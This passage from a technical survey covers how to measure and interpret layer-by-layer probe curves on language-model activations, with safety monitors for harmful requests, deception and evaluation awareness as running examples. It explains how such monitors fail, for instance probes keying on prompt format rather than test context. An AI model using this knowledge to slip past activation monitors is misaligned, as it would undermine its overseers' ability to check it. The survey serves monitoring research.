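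The bound is far too loose for comparing layers. In this family, usable information cannot exceed half the variance of the label, which is at most 0.5 nats, so an error of 0.315 nats covers most of the possible range. When two layers are compared, their errors could add up to 0.63 nats. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so reaching 0.01 nats would take about 9.9 million examples. With 450 prompts, the size of XSTest, the bound is about 1.5 nats and rules out nothing. Its value is theoretical, in that it shows that the estimate converges whatever the distribution. The formula contains the norms of the activations but not their number of dimensions.

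In practice, researchers measure the loss on held-out data, because an overfitted probe scored on its own training data would appear to extract nearly the full label entropy at every layer. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) train one model with the input and another without it, then subtract the first model's average held-out loss from the second's.

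A trained probe can do no better than the best function in V. Apart from sampling noise, the label entropy minus the probe's held-out loss is therefore a lower bound on usable information. Comparing two layers prompt by prompt on the same held-out set removes much of the noise. If the per-prompt difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats over 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.016 nats. That standard error doesn't include the variation from training the probes on a different sample.

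A poorly trained probe can make a layer seem to hold less usable information than it does. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the estimated usable information on test data was lowest after the tenth and last pass through the training data, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models became less certain of correct answers well before they started giving wrong ones.

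### Minimum description length

V-information doesn't account for how hard it is to find the best function in V. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this difficulty in their measure. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe compresses the labels, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must convey it in some form.

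In the variational code, Alice sends the probe. Each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number, and weights that don't need to be precise take few bits. In the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed, both sides train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process, so Alice never has to send the probe. The code is short when the probe learns quickly from a layer.

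Suppose Alice has 1,000 balanced labels to send. She sends the first 100 at 1 bit each, then the rest in blocks of 100, 200 and 600. The probe's average loss on these three blocks is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label at layer A, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 at layer B. The total is 330 bits for layer A and 430 for layer B. If both probes' losses would stay at 0.2 with more data, the two layers have the same V-information, and layer B's extra 100 bits reflect only slower learning.

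Voita and Titov tested the idea on ELMo, an early language model with an embedding layer and two layers above it. One task was to label parts of speech. In a control task, each word had a randomly chosen tag, which a probe can only memorise. On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed a longer variational code (267 kilobits against 163). Code length was also more reliable than accuracy for comparing the two upper layers. With one random seed, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the order. The code lengths were stable across seeds and clearly shorter at layer 1 (85 kilobits against 103).

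Description length gives each layer a score that suits a developer with few labelled examples, but the score depends on the number of labels to be sent. Once a monitor has been trained, only its final loss matters on each new request, so with plenty of labels V-information is closer to what an operator needs.

### The variational-bound account

In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) explain layerwise curves while keeping Shannon's definition of information. They treat the probe as an imperfect estimator of mutual information. Their estimate at each layer is the lower bound from Pimentel and colleagues, which is the label entropy minus the probe's log loss. The true mutual information cannot rise with depth, but the estimate can rise if a later layer separates the classes better, because the estimate is then closer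 to the true value.

For a linear probe, this estimate equals estimated V-information. Choi and colleagues treat a low value as an underestimate of the information that a better probe would correct. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, a low value can be correct because it measures how much information a particular reader can extract. The second interpretation suits a monitor that will use that reader.

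The variational account adds two theorems. By the first, if a linear probe separates two equally common classes by a margin d, its estimate is within e^(−d) nats of the true value. Choi and colleagues propose the margin as a measure of representation quality. However, the theorem doesn't limit the probe's weights, and doubling them doubles the margin. If the data have a clear gap between the classes, scaling up the weights can produce any margin, as raising k did for the XOR reader. The margin can rank layers only if the weights have a fixed limit and the activations share a common scale.

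The other theorem shows that accuracy constrains the estimate only loosely. With two equally common classes, 75% accuracy, and no probability below 0.01, the estimate can lie anywhere from −1.41 to 0.75 bits.

In their experiments on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, the linear estimate for recognising words peaked in the middle of the network. When they fine-tuned all the layers above the one they were reading, the estimate was higher throughout, so the later layers had kept information about the words in a form that the linear probe missed. The peak also flattened as they dropped rare words to make the task easier, so the shape of such a curve depends partly on the labels.

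### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure there is in a dataset for an observer with limited computing time to learn. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with it

The program's length is the epiplexity of the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but no fast observer can find the pattern in its output, so the output has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

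Finzi and colleagues criticise V-entropy on two grounds. It limits the time needed to apply a function but not the time needed to find it, so realistic training may be unable to find the best function in V. It also measures the unpredictability that remains after learning, but not how much the observer had to learn. The first criticism is a valid concern for large probes. It matters less for a linear probe, whose training problem is convex, although a shortage of labels can still keep the probe far from the best function.

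Epiplexity describes datasets, and Finzi and colleagues use it to compare sources of training data. Their definition has a conditional form that could in principle score a layer, with the activations as input and the safety label as output. The score would be hard to use, because high epiplexity does not mean that a concept is easy to read. One of their estimates takes the total loss during training and subtracts the final model's loss on the same data. In the example with Alice and Bob, where the final model's loss would be 200 bits, this gives 130 bits for layer A and 230 for layer B, so the layer that is harder to learn from scores higher. A layer with no readable trace of the concept would score close to zero, and so would one where a very short program reads the concept perfectly.

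Later work brings epiplexity closer to probing. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes Zhang and Levin's approximation of epiplexity, in which the observer is a fixed nonlinear transformation followed by a fitted linear readout. However, the approximation is meant for training a network and does not rank the layers of one that is already trained.

### Is it only probe loss under another name?

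For a single layerwise curve, measuring usable information adds almost nothing to measuring log loss. The label entropy is the same at every layer, so a plot of usable information is the log loss plot flipped, and both select the same best layer. Researchers can also arrive at the number without the theory. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) study how training examples leave traces in a language model. At each layer, they take the held-out loss of a baseline that ignores the activation and subtract the held-out loss of a linear probe that predicts the next token. They call the difference the Decodable Information Score, which is a standard estimate of V-information.

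Subtracting the probe's log loss from the label entropy matters when datasets have different proportions of harmful prompts. A log loss of 0.5 bits means 0.5 bits of usable information if half the prompts are harmful, and 0.311 bits if a quarter are. If a tenth are, the probe does slightly worse than one that ignores the activations. Curves for deception and prompt injection can be compared on the same axis only after this subtraction.

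The theory also explains why a second score computed by Dai and colleagues was negative in the early layers. For this score, they replaced the probe with the model's own output layer, which normally turns the last activation into predictions for the next token. A trained probe could have avoided a negative score by setting its weights to zero, but the output layer is one fixed function that cannot ignore its input, so it doesn't form a predictive family. After further training of various kinds, the probe's score had changed by between −0.10 and +0.05 nats, while the output layer's score had fallen by as much as 0.83 nats. Training had mostly changed how well the model's own readout worked and had hardly affected what a linear probe could extract.

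The condition on combined functions also gives a reason to expect a curve to rise at one step and not at another, which probe loss alone does not. A linear probe applied after a linear transformation is equivalent to a linear probe on the original activations, so if its weights have no limit, rotating, stretching or mixing the activations cannot raise the usable information. For a linear probe that reads all positions, a rise between two layers must come from a nonlinear operation, such as the MLP or the computation of attention weights. For a probe that reads only one token, even a linear step can raise the usable information by bringing in information from other positions.

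## Measuring a layerwise curve and giving its scores a scale

The definition of usable information takes a label, an activation and a family of readers as given. To draw a layerwise curve, a researcher has to choose all three, and these choices affect how high the curve is and where it peaks.

### From labels to a curve

Measuring a layerwise curve starts with a contrast set, the positive and negative examples that the probe has to separate. Any difference between the two groups can raise the probe's score, so researchers try to match them on everything but the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair pose the same task in a similar style and at a similar length, but one reads like a user asking for help and the other refers to a benchmark or test.

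The next choice is the token position. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares positions for probes that predict whether a model will output a particular marker. The best position was just before the model began reasoning, where one probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Deeper into the reasoning, scores on two of the benchmarks fell to near chance, but another probe reached 0.86 on a third benchmark at a later position. A layerwise curve therefore describes only the token position at which it was measured.

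A probe can also combine many positions, either by averaging all tokens equally or by learning how much weight to give each one, as an attention probe does. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. At their best layers, an attention probe was right 88% of the time and a linear probe 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, so the probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain the high score.

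Activations also need a common scale. Residual-stream vectors tend to get longer with depth, so a probe needs larger weights in early layers to produce the same score. A fixed penalty on large weights then constrains the probe more in those layers, so the penalty may cause part of the curve's rise. Standardising each coordinate largely fixes this. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training examples only, as in *Excess Separability* (2026), to keep information about the test examples out of the probe.

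One penalty strength may still suit some layers better than others. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tries five strengths between 0.01 and 100 for every probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data, which are separate from the training and test examples. It also uses the validation data to choose the layer, taking the earlier one if there is a tie.

When examples are too scarce for a separate validation set, cross-validation on the training data can replace it. Bajwa and Poesio split their training pairs into five folds, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold so that no probe was tested on a near-copy of an example it was trained on. They chose the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC out of 32, taking the earliest if there was a tie, and only then scored that layer on their test sets.

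The data used to choose the layer should also resemble the data the monitor will face. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of 80 for two lie detectors in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes at those layers separated the classes weakly or hardly at all on most of the evaluations. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, which were chosen with role-play data.

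### From loss to bits

Before subtracting a held-out loss in nats from the label's entropy, a researcher divides it by ln 2, or 0.693, to convert it to bits. For balanced labels and a loss of 0.35 nats:

0.35 / 0.693 = 0.505 bits

1 − 0.505 = 0.495 bits

If positive and negative examples are equally common, a probe with a loss of 0.35 nats has extracted about half of the information in the label. But if only 1% of the examples are positive, the label's entropy is 0.081 bits (0.056 nats), which is the most any probe can extract. A loss of 0.35 nats would then be about six times the loss from ignoring the activations and always predicting a 1% chance of a positive.

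Suppose a detector flags 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones. On balanced data, its flag carries 0.531 bits of information about the label. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector's flag carries 0.025 bits. Scores in bits can therefore be compared between layers tested on the same data, but comparing them between datasets also requires the base rates.

A probe trained on balanced data also needs a correction before its log loss is computed on data where positives are rare. At a base rate of 1%, the correction subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from its score s. Without it, the probe gives harmless prompts far too high a probability of harm, and its log loss can be very high even if it ranks the prompts well.

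### How noise creates peaks

An accuracy p measured on n independent examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on 200 examples, this is 2.1 percentage points. If all 40 layers of a model had a true accuracy of 90%, the best layer would appear to reach about 94.6%, because the largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean.

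In practice, the layers' sampling errors are not independent, because the layers share the test examples and neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of every pair of layers have a correlation of 0.9, the expected excess falls to about 1.4 points, which is still enough to create a peak on a flat curve.

To compare the peak layer with its neighbour, a researcher can count the examples on which only one of the two is right. If the peak layer alone is right on 8 of the 200 examples and its neighbour alone on 4, their accuracies differ by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the order could easily reverse on new examples.

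Cross-validation makes the noise harder to calculate because the folds share training data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) deals with this by running its whole procedure on noise unrelated to the labels. Its test for whether a probe beats chance uses a spread 1.4 times as wide as the theoretical one.

If a researcher picks the layer with the best test score and then reports that same score, the result includes this excess. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They defined the selection penalty as

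penalty = (best test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer chosen on validation data)

Over 36 combinations of network, dataset, and trained or random weights, it averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. In 9 of the 36, the intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the output layer, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer.

The excess seems smaller for language models. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the corresponding excess over twelve layers averaged between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. One likely reason is that in two of the three EEG datasets the validation and test recordings came from different people, so the excess there includes a real difference between the two sets as well as noise. A safety monitor applied to a new kind of conversation may be closer to the EEG case.

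### Control tasks and random networks

A probe's score reflects both how easily the label can be read from the activations and how much the probe itself can learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate the two with the random word tags that Voita and Titov later reused. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the first layer of ELMo above the embeddings, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small MLP with 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%, so the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the MLP's was 4.5.

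Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective at layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words are easier to recognise at layer 1, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably make the MLPs more selective. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did make it more selective, and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

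Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible reader memorises a list. A more practical objection for a safety monitor is that an operator doesn't mind if a probe learned part of the task itself, as long as it works on new requests. The operator can test that directly on held-out data.

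Control tasks are still useful when examples share something that a probe could exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning helps the model solve the task when it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use information beyond position.

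A second traditional baseline is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Alain and Bengio saw probe accuracy rise with depth in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly reports that simple probes on a randomly initialised BERT could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. This is possible because a random transformer still gives different words different vectors, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

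The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. In probing, this removes some false discoveries and makes the measured effects considerably smaller. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so twenty can be enough to get below 0.05. A single random network is a poor reference. When Jeon and colleagues drew two for the same case, the networks' scores differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

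A comparison with random networks can also explain the shape of a curve. In the EEG study, the largest intermediate peak that survived validation was 0.202 above the output layer's score, but the same network with random weights had a similar peak, so training had not created it.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Neither control tasks nor random networks reveal how well simple features of the text predict the real label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a stated set of simple features, O, and the ceiling is the best score available from the full input, I. For a numerical label T,

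floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Each is the share of the label's variance that an ideal reader could explain. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For labels that are categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance.

The probe's floor and ceiling are the same at every layer because the input is the same. Normalising therefore rescales and shifts the scores but cannot change which layer scores highest. It also shows how much of each score a reader could have achieved from the input alone, without the model.

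Garg estimates the floor by training several kinds of classifier on O and keeping the best. For published language-model probes, O consists of counts of short runs of letters or words. These counts retain most of the text, so an unlimited reader with world knowledge could predict far more from them than these classifiers do. The estimated floor therefore also depends on a bounded reader, and a better text classifier would raise it. Garg cannot estimate the ceiling for these probes and sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U.

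Garg recalculated four published claims. One is about Othello-GPT, a model trained on board-game moves. Another involves Marks and Tegmark's probes for whether a statement is true, and a third involves Chen and colleagues' probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations in which language models played users with one of these attributes specified.

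| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Truth, trained on facts about cities, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.92–0.98 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

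The truth results hold up well because wording learned from one dataset is useless on the other. Within a single dataset, wording alone can predict truth. Its accuracy is 0.97 to 0.99 for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe trained and tested on them can barely improve on it. Transfer can also fail. The probe on the larger model, Llama-2-70B, scored only 0.37 when it was trained on facts about cities and tested on the same facts negated. The floor was 0.35, well below chance, because the cues reverse when "not" is added. Garg does not compute U in such cases.

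For the user probes, a simple text classifier does about as well as a probe on the activations. The classifier leaves so little room for improvement that a difference of one or two points in accuracy changes the normalised score from positive to negative, so the raw scores are more informative. The classifier also relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. We can't tell from these conversations whether the model represents its user internally, because the role-played users were meant to reveal their attributes.

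The same calculation applies to Tsatsos's harmful-request probes, with AUROC in place of accuracy and a ceiling of 1. On XSTest, the probes close 55% to 75% of the gap between the text classifier's AUROC and that ceiling, but on OR-Bench they close only 8% to 56%.

### When the headroom disappears

Suppose a label depends on the simple features O and a hidden variable Z, such as the user's intent. The rest of the input, X, gives evidence about Z. Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways in this setting.

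Under weak target sensitivity, the label hardly depends on Z for a reader who already has O, and the floor rises to the ceiling. A dataset in which every harmful request contains an alarming word, and no harmless one does, would have this problem. Under weak identification, X reveals little about Z, and the ceiling falls to the floor. This would happen with prompts too short to show what the user wants. The corresponding bounds are

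headroom ≤ E[L(O)² · Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² · I(X; Z | O) / (2 · Var(T))

where L(O) limits how quickly the label can change with Z, M limits how much it can change in total, and I(X; Z | O) is the mutual information in nats between X and Z for a reader who has O. If any factor in a numerator is close to zero, no probe at any layer can show much.

This matters when a probe's score falls on new data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The correct weight for each study depends on its reported sampling variance and on how much true effects vary between studies, which is hidden. The probes predicted the logarithm of the total weight. The floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly in this artificial setting.

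| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On data with noisier studies, the probe's score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling fell even further, mainly because the noisier results contained less information about the hidden quantity. The probe's score stayed at about the same share of the ceiling, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model's representation had broken down. The probe's gain over a fixed baseline, the measure that conditional probing uses, roughly halved and would have suggested a breakdown. The model's own predictions did get much worse, with errors at least twice those of an estimator that knows the hidden quantity, so a steady share doesn't mean that the model performed well on the noisier data.

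A deception probe that scores lower on new conversations is a weaker monitor in either case, but the remedy differs. If the probe already recovers most of the headroom, retraining it will help little, and the monitor needs more evidence, such as a longer stretch of the conversation.

### Probes that read something else

Headroom controls only for the simple features that the researcher included in O. A more direct test is to change a suspected feature while keeping the concept fixed.

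Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context for probes meant to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B is in a test or in real use. Such probes usually train on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in both format and context. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: real user messages that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice or structured word problems, and the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark, which are test material in a casual format. She also matched the lengths of the two original training sets.

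| Share of prompts classified as a test (layer 24) | Standard training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. The layerwise accuracy curve did not reveal this. Devbunova reports results for layers 8 to 31, and at those layers the probe classified at least 98.8% of benchmark questions correctly but 94.3% to 94.6% of the reformatted user messages wrongly. A researcher looking only at the usual accuracy would have seen a high plateau and might have concluded that the model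 recognises tests from layer 8 onwards.

The second probe's scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because it was tested on new examples from the same four groups it trained on and could have learned what each source looks like. The casual test material is also only a stand-in, since an opening line from a dialogue benchmark hardly looks like a test, even to a human reader. Results on other datasets give further reason for caution. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, directions built by contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56, although one reached 0.931 on a single benchmark.

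Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately trained probes on the wrong images. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, they trained an ordinary linear probe on ResNet-50 and collected 50 images that it wrongly accepted, such as fields without a horse. They then trained a second probe with those false positives as its positive examples, so its training images never included the object. On real examples, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The weight vectors of each object's two probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

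Some of this similarity comes from the design, because the ordinary probe selected the images used to train its counterpart. In a separate test that avoids this problem, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the ordinary probes' scores fell from 83% to 55%. The pasted images may be unusual enough to confuse a probe in other ways, but the scores of probes trained to locate the object within the image fell only from 63% to 59%, so the ordinary probes evidently relied heavily on the backgrounds.

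Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also warn against choosing a layer by accuracy alone. In several late layers, they found that moving the activations in the probe's "dog" direction did not particularly raise the network's predictions for dog breeds, and they doubt that poor linear separability was the reason. They did not study systematically how this varies with depth. For a safety monitor, the equivalent of a new background is a harmless prompt with alarming words or a harmful prompt in polite language. A researcher can draw a separate curve for each kind of prompt.

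### What to publish with a curve

A published curve should show every layer the researcher probed and mark the one chosen on separate data. Its error bars should reflect the number of independent examples, which can be far smaller than the number of prompts. Garg, for example, calculated intervals for the locations of places in New York City by resampling whole complexes, because places within a complex are not independent. When prompts come in pairs or share a template, researchers should resample whole pairs or templates. Jeon and colleagues say researchers should also state what changes between repeated runs, because repeating a deterministic probe on the same split gives identical scores, which don't measure uncertainty.

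The floor should appear on the same plot as the curve. Garg recommends choosing the baseline for it before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several baselines of increasing richness if no single one is obvious. For harmful requests, these might be prompt length, then word counts, then a small text classifier. To support a claim that training gave the model a concept, the plot also needs a band of scores from random networks. An operator who only wants to know whether a monitor works can leave that band out.

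The text accompanying a layerwise curve should give the source of the labels, the base rate, the token position, the scaling, the probe and its penalty, and how many combinations of layer and position the researcher tried. It should report held-out loss in bits alongside AUROC, and include results on at least one dataset that breaks the most obvious link between the concept and its usual wording or format. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

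## How the choice of reader changes the layer at which a concept appears

A curve of probe accuracy across layers depends on both the network and the probe. A linear probe might first detect harmful intent at layer 12, while a small neural network detects it at layer 5 and an unlimited reader could detect it in the embeddings. All three results can be correct, so a claim that a concept is readable at a layer is incomplete unless it specifies the reader.

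### Larger families detect concepts earlier

Let W be a predictive family that contains every function in V and some others. MLP probes and linear probes are such a pair, because an MLP with at least two hidden units can reproduce any weighted sum. Every function in V is also available in W, so the lowest achievable log loss cannot be higher for W at any layer ℓ:

H_W(Y | A_ℓ) ≤ H_V(Y | A_ℓ)

Both start from the same label entropy, so the usable information under W is at least as high as under V at every layer.

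Suppose a researcher says that a concept appears at the first layer where usable information reaches a threshold τ:

ℓ_V(τ) = the smallest ℓ for which I_V(A_ℓ → Y) ≥ τ

Wherever V reaches the threshold, W reaches it too, so ℓ_W(τ) ≤ ℓ_V(τ), which means the larger family detects the concept at the same layer or earlier. No such rule holds for the peak. If V extracts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 bits at three successive layers, W could extract 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which would put its peak one layer later.

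For an unlimited reader that sees all token positions, the data processing inequality implies that a concept never becomes more readable from one layer to the next. Any concept this reader can find in a later layer is therefore already readable at the embeddings.

For readers between these extremes, the shift depends on how much of the network they can imitate. If W contains every function that first applies layer ℓ + 1 and then a function from V, then

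I_W(A_ℓ → Y) ≥ I_V(A_(ℓ+1) → Y)

A reader that can do this for every layer detects the concept at least one layer before V does, unless V already detects it in the embeddings. In the earlier XOR example, the label equals (a − b)² for bits a and b, so a reader that can square a weighted sum can compute the label without the network's hidden layer.

| Usable information about XOR, in bits | Raw bits | After the hidden layer |
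|---|---|---|
| Linear reader | 0 | 1 |
| Quadratic reader | 1 | 1 |
| Unlimited reader | 1 | 1 |

### The cost of a stronger probe

These inequalities describe the best function in each family, which training may not find. The expected loss of a trained probe on new examples therefore adds a third part to the remaining entropy and the V-entropy gap:

expected loss = H(Y | A_ℓ) + gap + loss from imperfect training

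Using a larger family of probes shrinks the gap, but it usually increases the loss from imperfect training because the same examples have to determine more weights. With few labels, an MLP probe can therefore do worse than a linear probe and make a concept seem to appear at a later layer.

A stronger probe also gives weaker evidence about where the network computes a concept. A probe that can imitate three layers may detect a concept at layer 5 that the network does not put into linear form until layer 8, because the probe does part of the computation itself. A researcher who wants to locate the computation therefore learns more when a weak probe succeeds than when a strong one does. A weak probe's failure is harder to interpret.

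### Othello-GPT: the same board under two labels

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained in 2022 on move sequences from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps between two of the player's own. The network receives only the list of moves and predicts a legal next move. The researchers used probes to test whether its activations encode the state of the board.

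Garg reports that their nonlinear probes identified squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.98, while linear probes reached only 0.76 to 0.79. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and found that a linear probe was enough.

Garg reran both versions on 1,000 games of random legal moves and added a baseline classifier as a floor. For each square, the classifier's input records whether a player has placed a disc there, which player and how long ago. The classifier doesn't simulate flips, so its input shows every disc in its original colour. Always guessing the most common answer scores 0.46.

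| Label | Floor | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for colours does worse than an ensemble of decision trees that sees only a summary of the moves and has no access to the network. Even a linear classifier on the same summary scores 0.76. When Garg added the network's activations to a linear classifier's input alongside the move summary, its accuracy fell by 0.001 for colours and rose by 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs".

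A weaker floor classifier would have made the colour probe look better. Given only the move number and the square's position, the floor classifier scores 0.62, and the linear probe appears to recover a third of the headroom. Most of that apparent success comes from information about who placed each disc.

The "mine/theirs" and "black/white" labels differ by an XOR with the player to move. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let p be +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc is black when m · p = +1. If the activations represent m and p along separate directions, no weighted sum of m and p gives this product, but a quadratic reader can compute it as ½(m + p)² − 1, and an MLP can learn a similar combination.

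When Black moves next, "mine" and "black" are the same label, so a linear probe trained only on those positions should read colour about as well as ownership. The original linear probe's failure therefore shows that the network doesn't encode colour in one fixed direction, but the network may still represent the board.

The MLP's score of 0.89 also illustrates a drawback of a stronger probe. The number of moves almost always determines whose turn it is, so an ideal reader could probably translate ownership into colour and score close to 0.99. Garg notes that the probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and that their scores are lower bounds.

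For a limited monitor, changing the label helped more than changing the probe. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised colour accuracy from 0.74 to 0.89, but a linear probe for ownership reached 0.99, and a simple rule converts ownership to colour. Similarly, a model might represent whether an instruction conflicts with its current task, but not whether the instruction is malicious in general. A failed linear probe for malice would then be a reason to try other labels before concluding that the model has no such representation.

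### Polynomial probes of adjustable cost

The families in these comparisons differ in kind, but a monitor can also grow in small steps. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms of increasing degree to a linear probe. Up to degree n, the score of an activation x is

s_n = b + w · x + Σ_k Σ_r λ_(k,r) (u_(k,r) · x)^k

where k runs from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64. For each degree k, the probe projects the activation onto 64 learned directions, raises each result to the power k and takes a weighted sum. With n = 1, it is an ordinary linear probe.

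Using only 64 directions per degree keeps the probe small. In Gemma-3-27B, where an activation has 5,376 numbers, an unrestricted degree-2 term alone would need about 29 million weights. The full degree-5 probe has 1.38 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first, freeze it, and then add and train higher-degree terms one degree at a time. An operator can therefore stop at any degree and still have a working classifier. The operator can also vary the number of terms by prompt, computing another only while the estimated probability of harm is close to 0.5. In their experiments, this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

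The probes were tested on harmful requests from WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training prompts, many written to evade detection. F1 balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. The bilinear probe in the table uses products of pairs of activation coordinates. The MLP probe has about as many parameters as the polynomial probe.

| Test F1, % | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial, degree 5 |
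|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The gains over the linear probe are small and don't always carry over from validation data. For Qwen, the polynomial beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on validation prompts, which came from the same source as the training prompts, but by only 0.04 on the test set. Extra terms sometimes lowered the scores of both the polynomials and the MLPs, although a larger family cannot have a higher minimum loss. F1 also doesn't necessarily improve when log loss does.

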